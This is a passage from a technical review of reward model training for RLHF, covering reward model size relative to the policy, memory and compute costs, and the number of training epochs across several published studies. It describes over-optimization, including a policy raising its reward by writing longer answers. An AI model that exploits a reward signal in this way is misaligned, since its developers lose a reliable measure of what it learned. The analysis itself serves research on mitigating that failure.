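The largest proxy had 3 billion parameters, fewer than many current reward models. Its training labels were perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. The gold model and the proxies also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have shared some errors that human judges would have caught.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxy reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. The later paper *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* gives some reason to doubt this, since held-out loss predicted over-optimization poorly among its small reward models.

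Liu and colleagues looked for over-optimization in best-of-N sampling on five tasks with checkable answers, so they didn't need a gold model. Over the range of N they tested, results kept improving for all their reward models, except the one with 1.7 billion parameters on GPQA. Their smaller models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, kept improving there too, so this single exception is weak evidence that size affects over-optimization.

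The formulas describe how far a policy can usefully move but not how long it takes to get there, which also depends on reward variance. Benchmark accuracy is a weaker guide to performance with PPO than with best-of-N sampling, so the three or four points that Malik and colleagues gained by moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters may do little for a developer who trains with PPO.

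## Sizing the reward model against the policy

Developers usually choose the policy's size first, because people will run the policy long after training ends. The reward model is used only during training, so developers have more freedom in choosing its size. Some published recipes use a reward model smaller than the policy, some use one of the same size, and some use a larger one.

### Three rules

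The main arguments for a smaller reward model are that it takes less compute and that judging an answer is easier than writing one. A reader can often see a hole in a proof without being able to repair it. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to this second argument. They trained one model to solve school mathematics problems and another, the verifier, to pick a correct solution from many attempts, and they varied the two sizes separately. Enlarging the solver helped more than enlarging the verifier, and small verifiers worked well with much larger solvers. But the verifier only chose among finished solutions, and no policy was trained against it, so its mistakes could do far less harm than they would in PPO.

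Making the reward model the same size as the policy is mainly convenient. The reward model can start from the policy's own SFT checkpoint, the kind of starting point that worked best in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. A copy of the reward model can then become the value function and fit on the same hardware. With LoRA, all of PPO's networks can share one frozen set of weights and differ only in their small adapters.

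The argument for a larger reward model is that it tends to be more accurate and harder to over-optimize. It also takes less compute than its size suggests, because PPO only uses the reward model to score answers and doesn't train it.

### What a large reward model costs

PPO keeps four networks in memory. It trains the policy and the value function, and keeps the reward model and the reference policy frozen. A frozen network takes 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format. A network in training takes about 16, because each parameter also needs 2 bytes for its gradient and, with the standard Adam optimizer, 12 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages.

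A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. A training step takes about six, because it also includes a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. For each token of an answer, the policy needs about eight operations per parameter, two to generate the token and six for training. The value function also needs about eight, two for its estimate and six for training. The reference policy and the reward model need about two each.

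The table applies these figures to an 8-billion-parameter policy. Memory is in gigabytes, and the last row gives billions of operations per answer token.

| | 8B reward model, 8B value function | 70B reward model, 8B value function | 70B reward model, 70B value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Reference policy | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Reward model | 16 | 140 | 140 |
| Value function | 128 | 128 | 1,120 |
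| Total memory | 288 | 412 | 1,404 |
| Operations per token | 160 | 284 | 780 |

This estimate leaves out the prompt, the attention mechanism's extra work and the memory for intermediate results, so real systems will differ, but the comparison is clear enough. The large reward model alone adds 43% to the memory and 78% to the arithmetic. Copying it into the value function, as InstructGPT's recipe does, makes both totals almost five times as large as in the first column. Most of the extra memory and arithmetic from using a large reward model in PPO therefore comes from the large value function. A developer can avoid this by starting the value function from the SFT model, or by using GRPO, which has no value function. GRPO with a reference policy needs 160 gigabytes of memory with the small reward model and 284 with the large one.

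Running time may grow even less than the amount of computation, because a policy generates its answer one token at a time while a reward model processes the whole answer at once. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that generating answers took more than 95% of PPO training time. The policy and the smaller reward model each had 13 billion parameters. If the reward model and value function accounted for all of the remaining 5%, and their running time grew in proportion to their size, enlarging both to 70 billion parameters would lengthen the run by about 22%. Software that generates answers faster would make that percentage higher.

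Training the reward model can add even more time. Ivison and colleagues needed about ten hours to train the 13-billion-parameter reward model and three days for PPO. At the same speed per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter reward model would take about 54 hours to train, about three-quarters as long as the PPO run. The same reward model can be used in many PPO runs, though, so a developer who expects to repeat PPO has to train it only once.

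### Small gains on broad benchmarks

Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters from Tülu 2 models. They used two datasets: UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4, and a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six sources. They then used each reward model to train the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 policy with PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | School mathematics after PPO | Average of 11 benchmarks after PPO |
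|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Before PPO, the policy scored 46.0 on school mathematics and 56.8 on average. The larger reward models beat the smaller ones by 4.2 and 2.3 points in best-of-16 sampling, but by only 0.6 and 0.2 points in the average score after PPO. Changing the reward model's training data had a larger effect on that average. At 13 billion parameters, PPO averaged only 57.3 with a reward model trained on StackExchange votes, but 62.2 with one trained on the same number of UltraFeedback pairs.

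The larger reward models had some advantages that the average score doesn't show. With prompts from the mathematics benchmark's training set, PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's mathematics score from 46% to 62%. The 70-billion-parameter UltraFeedback model also worked better with a weak KL penalty. When Ivison and colleagues reduced the penalty coefficient β, the policy's average score fell sharply with the 13-billion-parameter reward model but much less with the larger one. They therefore used a β of 0.05 with the small reward models and 0.0325 with the large ones, which makes the comparison fairer than a single value would. They recommend a large reward model, but add that a small one performs almost as well and is an option when compute is limited.

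In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues found gains of a similar size. They trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same chat, mathematics and code data, then used each to train a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 policy. The table gives the policy's average score on five benchmarks, which was 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

| Algorithm | Answers per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
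|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model added between 0.6 and 1.6 points. With four answers per prompt, it also gave a slightly better policy than the smaller one did with sixteen. Using the larger model therefore takes less compute than going from four answers to sixteen, which quadruples the amount of generation and training.

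The gains came mainly from reasoning tasks. On AlignBench, which measures how well answers match general preferences, the smaller reward model had a clear advantage. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted noise in the preference labels. They did not test this, but it is plausible because preference labels, unlike the correctness of mathematics and code solutions, depend partly on who is judging.

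### Larger gains and steadier training

Other experiments found a clearer benefit from larger reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang et al.) trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from Qwen2.5 Instruct models on the same 82,000 pairs. Their RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 at 7 billion parameters to 95.2 at 72 billion. The paper then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter policy that Nvidia had already trained on mathematics and code.

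The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the highest ArenaHard score under style control, an adjustment that removes the advantage of longer and more heavily formatted answers. With the smallest reward model, the policy's score differed greatly with and without that adjustment because, according to the training curves, the policy was raising its reward by writing longer answers. Answer lengths stayed much steadier with the largest reward model. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, while programming scores differed by less than 1%.

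The design probably exaggerates the disadvantage of small reward models. Wang and colleagues used the same recipe throughout, with no KL penalty. Yet they report in the same paper that small reward models need a KL penalty and some reshaping of the scores to keep training stable, while the 72-billion-parameter one needs neither. A developer with a small reward model would presumably use those safeguards, as Ivison and colleagues did when they gave theirs a larger β. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a large reward model needs fewer safeguards than it is that a large one produces a much better policy when both sizes are well tuned.

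Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) describes reward models that score the steps of a solution as well as its result. Replacing a 1.5-billion-parameter version with a 7-billion-parameter one improved two 7-billion-parameter policies by 3.0 to 3.8 points on mathematics and graduate-level science.

*Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 Instruct models of four sizes as the reward model for a 7-billion-parameter policy that learns when to use tools to examine an image. On V*, which tests whether a model can find small details in large images, the policy started at 69.1. It reached 80.1 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, 85.9 with 14 billion, 88.0 with 32 billion and 90.1 with 72 billion. More than half of the total gain from size came from the first doubling, and the rest took a further fivefold increase. Gains flattened similarly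 on the two other image benchmarks.

### Judges and policies in creative writing

The most systematic experiment on the two sizes comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026). It varied the sizes of both the reward model and the policy on short-story writing, a task with no checkable answer. Each of the generative reward models, called judges in the paper, reads two stories written for the same prompt and names the better one.

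Like Gao's team, Raychev and colleagues used a large model in place of human readers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel roughly 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and used these labels to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

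There were two versions of the judge at each size. The answer-only judge was trained with supervised fine-tuning to give its verdict immediately. The thinking judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict and was trained with GRPO, using a reward for correct verdicts.

The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with online DPO. At each step, the current policy generated two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders, since a judge may favour whichever story comes first. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the trainer discarded the pair. Otherwise, it updated the policy with the usual DPO loss. Ordinary DPO would have reused a fixed set of pairs, so the judge would never have compared the new kinds of story that a changing policy produces.

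Every ten steps, Raychev and colleagues saved stories from the policy for the gold judge to compare. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in other units:

P(i beats j) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400) )

where R is the rating. A lead of 100 points means that the gold judge should prefer the higher-rated policy's story about 64% of the time. The table gives the average of the five highest ratings in each run for the largest models.

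| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1467 | about 1326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

Enlarging an answer-only judge continued to help after it was larger than the policy. Moving from a 4-billion-parameter judge to a 14-billion-parameter one added 163 points, so the gold judge should prefer the resulting stories about 72% of the time. Doubling the size of the policy instead added 178 points with a smaller increase in parameters.

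The pattern was less regular with thinking judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did better than the 14-billion one. Format could also matter more than a large difference in size. The policy trained with the 14-billion thinking judge rated below the one trained with the 4-billion answer-only judge, even though the thinking judges were more accurate on stored pairs at every size.

Raychev and colleagues fitted the runs with a formula in which doubling a model's size adds a fixed number of points. For answer-only judges, the fit gives 136 points per doubling of the judge and 176 per doubling of the policy. For thinking judges, the figures are 116 and 119. The fit accounts for 95% of the variation among the 16 combinations of sizes and formats, but it has six coefficients and a typical error of 51 points. It also averages over the whole range of sizes. From 4 to 14 billion parameters,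 the measured gain from a larger answer-only judge was about 90 points per doubling, so the fitted 136 is probably too high for judges larger than the policy.

A more basic reason for caution is that Raychev and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they did not measure how much the ratings vary by chance. They also used the same gold judge to choose the five best snapshots and to provide the ratings. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family. The gold judge is itself an answer-only model, so it and the answer-only judges may share preferences that human readers don't have.

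A high rating also didn't guarantee varied writing. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak had the same opening line. A person reading several would probably object, but the gold judge compared only two stories at a time.

### Whether there is a best ratio

A rule such as "use a reward model a tenth the size of the policy" implies that a larger policy needs a larger reward model, which is a stronger claim than "larger is better until the cost is too high". To test the stronger claim, a developer would have to enlarge the reward model by the same factor for a small policy and a large one, and check whether the large policy gains more.

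The creative-writing experiment can't answer this. Either the judge or the policy had 4 billion parameters in every run, so the two never grew together. The fitted formula also assumes that the benefit of a larger judge is the same for every policy. For answer-only judges it has the form

rating = constant + 176 · log₂(policy size) + 136 · log₂(judge size)

For a fixed policy, this rises with the judge's size forever. A best ratio appears only when the two models have to share a budget. If each policy parameter costs a and each judge parameter costs c, the highest rating for a given budget comes from spending in proportion to the two slopes, with 176/312, or 56%, on the policy and 44% on the judge. The ratio of the sizes is then

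judge size / policy size = (136/176) · (a/c)

The best size for the reward model relative to the policy depends heavily on which resource the developer wants to limit. If it is the total number of parameters, the reward model should be about 0.8 times the size of the policy. If it is arithmetic, the reward model should be about 1.9 times as large as the policy, because the policy and its reference copy need about ten operations per parameter for each token, while a reward model that reads every story twice needs four. If it is memory, the reward model should be about 7 times as large, because the policy and reference copy take 18 bytes per parameter and the reward model takes 2. These numbers are only an illustration, and Raychev and colleagues warn against using their fit to allocate compute. But the numbers show why a rule stated only as a ratio of parameters is unlikely to suit every developer.

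The better way to split parameters between the policy and the judge also depended on the type of judge. With 12 billion parameters in total and an answer-only judge, an 8-billion policy and a 4-billion judge did better than the reverse, by 1645 to 1513. With a thinking judge, the 4-billion policy and 8-billion judge did better, by 1488 to 1402. A thinking judge has to write out its reasoning, so the two pairings take different amounts of compute to run.

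Hou and colleagues varied the policy more widely, from 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 to 1.9 percentage points as the policy grew. The gain also shrank with policy size when they used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, which was at least as large as every policy. A simpler explanation than the largest policy outgrowing its reward model is that large policies start with higher scores and have less left to gain. Gao and colleagues saw the same thing in their comparison of two policies.

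*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to the right test. It ran PPO on four policies with several published reward models and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks. Two of the policies were Qwen2.5 Instruct models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the reward models included a smaller and a larger model from each of two series.

| Policy | Before PPO | InternLM2, 7B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork, 8B | Skywork, 27B |
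|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 64.3 | 65.3 | 66.1 | 66.6 |

The 32-billion-parameter policy gained slightly less than the small policy from the larger reward model in each series. The larger InternLM2 model improved the result by 1.2 points with the small policy and 1.0 with the large one, and the larger Skywork model by 0.8 and 0.6. If large policies needed large reward models, the large policy should have gained more. The differences are far too small to prove that large policies benefit less, and the two Skywork models start from different model families, but the results don't support a fixed ratio of reward model size to policy size.

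The strongest hint in favour of sizing the reward model against the policy comes from the thinking judges in the creative-writing experiment. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the two smallest policies were still at or near their best when the recorded training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion policy at around step 130. Larger policies may have exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner. But the 8-billion policy reached the highest peak, and larger policies trained with the answer-only judge did not show this early decline. If the pattern holds up, it is a reason to stop earlier or check more often when the policy is larger than its judge, but not necessarily to use a larger judge.

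### Why the studies differ

Reported gains from a larger reward model range from a fraction of a point to more than 100 Elo points, partly because they are measured with different metrics. A broad benchmark average includes tests that preference training hardly affects, such as recall of facts, and these dilute any gain elsewhere. An Elo rating from the judge whose preferences the policy is learning isn't diluted in this way and has no upper limit.

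The range of sizes matters too. Raychev and colleagues started at 0.6 billion parameters, where a judge may miss much of what makes one story better than another. Ivison and colleagues started at 13 billion. If returns diminish as they did on the image tasks, the same proportional increase in size should help less when the model is already larger.

The source of the labels may explain why the larger reward model did worse on general preferences in one study while larger judges did better on creative writing in another. Raychev and colleagues took their labels from a single model, whose choices follow a consistent rule that a larger judge can learn more exactly. Labels from many people contain disagreements that no reward model can learn, and Hou and colleagues suspected that their larger model had fit that noise. Larger reward models might therefore improve less on taste when trained on human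 labels than the Elo figures suggest.

Training methods can also matter more than size. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* introduces a reward model that learns to tell whether two answers came from the same policy, then scores each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers also trained ordinary reward models on the same human rankings, without the extra pretraining or the reference answers, and used each reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO.

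| Reward model size | Ordinary training | With reference answers | With reference answers and extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 57.6 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| 7B | 59.7 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

Making the ordinary reward model almost four times larger added 2.1 points, while applying the new method to the smaller model added 5.0. The 1.8-billion-parameter version also did better than a published 72-billion-parameter reward model, which brought the same policy to 60.5. That comparison is not quite fair, because the larger model was not given reference answers during PPO. But many developers have such answers, for instance in their supervised fine-tuning data, and could try giving them to a small reward model before moving to a large one.

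## Experiments on the number of passes over the data

Comparing one epoch with two is one of the easier experiments to run in reward model training, because a second epoch only needs more time on the same machines, while a larger model needs more memory and often different hardware. Even so, few groups have published numerical results. Malik and colleagues note that developers trained several recent reward models for two or more epochs without discussing any tests behind the choice. Their own test, run for RewardBench 2, is the most detailed one published.

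### The RewardBench 2 sweep

Malik and colleagues trained reward models for one, two and three epochs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Nine of the 15 runs started from Tülu 3 8B SFT and used the 270,000 Tülu pairs, at three different learning rates. At the middle rate, they repeated the comparison with the 80,000 Skywork pairs, and with the Tülu pairs starting from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The table gives average RewardBench 2 scores. Learning rates are in millionths, so 3 means 0.000003.

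| Starting checkpoint | Preference data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu pairs | 1 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu pairs | 3 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu pairs | 20 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork pairs | 3 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Tülu pairs | 3 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

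With the Tülu model and the Tülu pairs, the effect of a second epoch depended on the learning rate. A second epoch raised the score by 2.9 points at the lowest rate and by 3.5 at the middle one. At the highest rate it lowered the score by 2.7 points, and a third epoch lowered it by another 3.1. The data, starting checkpoint and loss were the same in all of these runs.

Each combination has only one run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Elsewhere in the same project, two runs with identical settings ended about a point apart. Changes of around three points are probably real, particularly as the results at the two lower learning rates agree. The gains of 1.1 points with the Skywork pairs and 0.3 with the Qwen model are too small to count as evidence for a second epoch.

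Training for three epochs gave a lower average than training for two in all five rows, though the difference was only 0.1 points in the first. After this sweep, Malik and colleagues continued with only one and two epochs.

The overall average hides some larger changes because the small ties domain makes up a sixth of it. With the Qwen model, the second epoch raised the ties score from 47.5 to 62.4, while the average over the other five domains fell from 66.6 to 64.0. With the Skywork pairs, the average without ties kept rising, from 67.9 to 68.6 and then 69.2. Leaving out ties makes little difference for the Tülu model trained on the Tülu pairs. The second epoch still raises its average by about three points at the lower learning rates and lowers it by 2.4 at the highest. The effect of the learning rate therefore remains without ties, but the last two rows don't support any general rule.

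### Learning rate multiplied by epochs

The learning rate and the number of epochs both affect how far training can move the network from its starting checkpoint. With the Adam optimizer, each update changes a weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. If the batch size and the shape of the schedule stay the same, tripling the epochs therefore allows about as much total movement as tripling the learning rate. This means one can order the nine runs with the Tülu model and the Tülu pairs by the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs.

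| Learning rate × epochs | Setting | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rate 1, one epoch | 57.2 |
| 2 | Rate 1, two epochs | 60.1 |
| 3 | Rate 1, three epochs | 60.0 |
| 3 | Rate 3, one epoch | 60.0 |
| 6 | Rate 3, two epochs | 63.5 |
| 9 | Rate 3, three epochs | 61.9 |
| 20 | Rate 20, one epoch | 55.6 |
| 40 | Rate 20, two epochs | 52.9 |
| 60 | Rate 20, three epochs | 49.8 |

Apart from a difference of 0.1, the scores rise to a single peak and then fall. The two settings with a product of 3 have the same score, although one used each pair three times and the other once. This suggests that a second epoch helped at the lower rates because one epoch was too little training, and hurt at the highest rate because one epoch was already too much.

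Malik and colleagues don't make this calculation, which assumes they used the same batch size and schedule shape throughout. It also fits rather poorly with the InstructGPT paper's report that performance was sensitive to the number of epochs but not to changes of up to 50% in the learning rate. However, a 50% change is smaller than a doubling, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

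The sweep has no learning rate between 3 and 20 millionths, where one-epoch training may work best, so the 3.5-point gain at the middle rate could overstate the advantage of two epochs over a well-tuned single epoch. The most useful run to add would be a single epoch at 6 millionths. If it scored about 63.5, a developer could get the benefit of the second epoch by raising the learning rate, at half the compute. If it scored clearly lower, seeing the same pairs again would have some benefit beyond that of a higher learning rate.

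Later results from the same project suggest the same. After the sweep, Malik and colleagues tried one and two epochs with various learning rates, starting checkpoints and datasets. They listed the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting checkpoint and data, and eight of these models had trained for two epochs. That is close to half, as expected if one and two epochs work about equally well once the learning rate is tuned. The count is only a rough guide, because they did not try every setting for every combination.

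### Policies trained with these reward models

In the same project, Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, including four pairs whose listed settings differ only in the number of epochs. These pairs show whether the differences in benchmark score carry over to the policy. All the runs started from the same policy, which scored 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward model | Learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
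|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Tülu 3 8B, Tülu and Skywork pairs | 1 | 1 | 64.8 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Final Tülu 3 8B, Tülu and Skywork pairs | 1 | 2 | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu pairs | 1 | 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu pairs | 1 | 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu pairs | 20 | 1 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Tülu pairs | 20 | 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
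| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Skywork pairs | 3 | 1 | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, Skywork pairs | 3 | 2 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

The first three pairs belong to the nine sound Tülu-based reward models whose policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Within that group, the number of epochs made almost no difference. Policies averaged 60.2 with the five reward models trained for one epoch and about 59.9 with the four trained for two or three.

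The reward model trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate looks badly overtrained on the benchmark, where it scored lowest of the nine, yet it raised the policy to 60.2. Benchmark gains from extra training didn't carry over to the policy either. In the first pair, a second epoch added 3.9 points on the benchmark but didn't improve the policy.

Malik and colleagues conclude that training for several epochs does not inherently hurt the policy. This is a fair reading, although the reward model trained for more epochs gave a slightly worse policy in all four pairs, by 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 points. Two PPO runs with identically trained reward models differed by 0.8 points, so the three smaller gaps are weak evidence by themselves. All four differences would also point the same way by chance one time in eight. The largest drop came with the Skywork-only reward models, which had not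 trained on the dataset that supplied the PPO prompts. Extra epochs may be riskier when the reward model's training prompts differ from the policy's prompts, but one pair is not enough to show this.

The harm from overtraining was clearer in best-of-N sampling. Going from one epoch to three at the highest learning rate lowered the best-of-16 score by 3.5 points. Going from one epoch to two raised the score slightly in both pairs that tested it, by 0.7 and 0.8 points, and a third epoch at the lowest rate lowered it by 1.0. The number of epochs therefore matters more to a developer who plans to use the reward model for best-of-N sampling than to one who plans to use PPO.

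The choice of benchmark also affects whether the overtraining is visible. Malik and colleagues ran the same reward models on the original RewardBench and on RM-Bench. For the pair at the highest learning rate, the scores rose slightly with three epochs, from 76.2 to 77.0 on RewardBench and from 65.9 to 66.3 on RM-Bench, while the RewardBench 2 score fell by almost six points.

They also tested agreement with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different chatbots. Going from one epoch to three at the highest learning rate lowered agreement from 62.5% to 59.5%, and going from two to three at the lowest rate lowered it from 62.6% to 60.6%. In the two comparisons of one epoch with two, agreement changed by only 0.1 points. This is some evidence against a third epoch, even at a low learning rate where the RewardBench 2 score barely changes.

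### Two developers who found one epoch best

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia tried training the 72-billion-parameter reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* for more than one epoch, but a single epoch gave the best results. They do not report the longer runs' scores or number of epochs. The single epoch took about 320 updates, with 82,000 pairs in batches of 256.

The Nvidia model's learning rate was 2e-6, between the two rates at which a second epoch helped Malik and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models. A high learning rate therefore probably doesn't explain the Nvidia result, though rates are hard to compare across model sizes because larger models usually need lower ones. The Nvidia model was also nine times as large and trained on less than a third as many pairs. Without runs that change one of these factors at a time, there is no way to tell which mattered.

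Cohere's report of a catastrophic collapse on a second epoch might have more to do with the learning rate. In the first stage of training in *Command A*, the rate peaked at 40 millionths, twice the highest rate in the RewardBench 2 sweep. If Cohere saw the collapse at a similar rate, we would expect some damage from a second epoch. But Cohere doesn't give the settings under which the collapse happened. Its first stage also used 1,024 pairs per update, and large batches generally tolerate higher learning rates. Even at the highest rate in the RewardBench 2 sweep, the score fell by about three points per epoch, which doesn't look like a collapse.

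### An ensemble that needed three epochs

The clearest case for longer training comes from an experiment that measured over-optimization directly. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of ensemble, one made of three separate reward models and the other a single network with three scoring layers (a "multi-head" model). In both, an answer's reward was the lowest of its three scores.

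The experiments used OPT, a family of open language models from Meta. The policy and the reward models each had 1.3 billion parameters, and a gold reward model with 6.7 billion stood in for human judgement. PPO ran for 15 epochs, long enough to cause over-optimization with an ordinary reward model, and the results were averaged over three seeds.

Ahmed and colleagues found that the ensemble of separate reward models failed to prevent over-optimization when they trained each member for one epoch. Each member needed at least three epochs. The multi-head model did about as well after one.

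The number of updates may explain part of this. The preference dataset had about 10,000 pairs and each update used 64 of them, so an epoch was about 156 updates. Three epochs come to about 470 updates, slightly fewer than the 520 in InstructGPT's single epoch. The finding may therefore have more to do with training for long enough on a small dataset than with repeating the data.

That explanation doesn't account for the multi-head model, which had the same data and needed only one epoch. Separate reward models may also need longer training to diverge, since taking the lowest score is useful only if the members disagree. But the multi-head model has even less room for disagreement, because its three scores come from the same hidden state. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the multi-head model is less affected when the data leave open which features of an answer matter, but they don't test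 this.

Three passes helped even though Ahmed and colleagues used a version of the dataset with 25% label noise. This makes the result more surprising, because a network has more opportunity to memorize wrong labels in three passes than in one. The longer training improved the gold score of the resulting policy, which is the measure that matters most to a developer, whereas most other reports on epochs rely on held-out loss or accuracy. The main limitation is that these reward models were much smaller than those trained by Nvidia and by Malik and colleagues.

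### Five epochs without a clear drop

In *A Long Way to Go*, researchers trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward models on three datasets for five epochs and recorded the score gap on every training pair after each epoch. They wanted to learn which pairs are easy for a reward model, not to test the effect of training length. They report that held-out accuracy did not fall significantly by the end of the run, but give no accuracy figures for the fifth epoch.

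Accuracy had little room to fall on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions. An ordinary reward model reached only 61.5% on it, and always choosing the longer answer gave 55.7%. The other two datasets are more informative because accuracy was higher, at 70% on technical questions from StackExchange and 80% on synthetic dialogues. Held-out loss may also have risen while accuracy stayed level, so the run doesn't rule out the kind of overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues reported.

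The score gaps are better evidence. Averaged over the second to fifth epochs, the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers was close to zero for most training pairs, and it changed little from one epoch to the next. A reward model that had memorized its data would score the chosen answer clearly higher on nearly every pair, so these models had not memorized most of their pairs after five epochs. This is hard to reconcile with Cohere's statement that reward models tend to memorize their data, at least if it is meant as a general rule.

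When these models scored two answers far apart, they usually gave the longer answer the higher score, whether or not it was the preferred one. Further epochs seem to have done little to correct this early reliance on length.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The two-epoch LoRA recipe in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* involves much more training than the number of epochs suggests. Each update used only 16 pairs, so one epoch over 400,000 pairs took about 25,000 updates, and the held-out loss levelled off only after more than that. The paper reports no later rise in the loss, so the third epoch seems to have neither helped nor hurt.

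For full fine-tuning, the researchers used one epoch with 512 pairs per update and a learning rate of 2 millionths, compared with 10 millionths for LoRA. On 400,000 pairs, one epoch of full fine-tuning would take about 780 updates, while two epochs with LoRA would take 50,000. The two recipes differ in much more than the number of epochs, so the choice of one epoch for full fine-tuning is not evidence that a second would have harmed the model. Malik and colleagues got a better reward model from two epochs than from one at learning rates in a range that includes 2 millionths.

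The LoRA loss curve may also make the second epoch look more useful than it was. The runs used a cosine schedule, so if the curve comes from a single three-epoch run, the loss after the first epoch would be higher than in a run planned for one epoch.

### Checkpoints of a thinking judge

All of these experiments measure training length in whole epochs. The creative-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues includes a finer test. They saved the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge every 50 steps during its GRPO training and used each saved version to train a policy. The table gives each version's accuracy on held-out pairs of human-written stories.

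| GRPO steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 59.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

Accuracy was still rising at the last checkpoint, step 300, so the usual practice of keeping the most accurate version would have selected that one. But the gold judge scored the policy trained with the step-250 judge (79.2% accuracy) higher than the policy trained with the step-300 judge (82.3%).

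The 300 training steps used 16 prompts each, so they covered at most 4,800 of the roughly 21,800 training pairs. That is less than a quarter of one epoch, so repeated data can't explain this result. It isn't overfitting in the usual sense either, because held-out accuracy was still improving. A more likely explanation is that the held-out pairs were stories by people, while the judge had to compare stories by a policy that kept changing. Training can make a judge better at the first task and worse at the second. Raychev and colleagues suggest one way this could happen, though they did not test it. GRPO rewards only the final verdict, so a judge may learn reasoning that leads to the right label on familiar stories but fails on unfamiliar ones.

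The result is weaker than it looks from the accuracy figures. Raychev and colleagues do not give the size of the difference between the two policies, and they describe no repeated runs that would show how much policies vary by chance. They also trained the policies on 40,000 prompts (about 210 steps), compared with 90,000 (about 470 steps) in the main experiment. The shorter run could matter because the ranking of judges can change as policy training continues.

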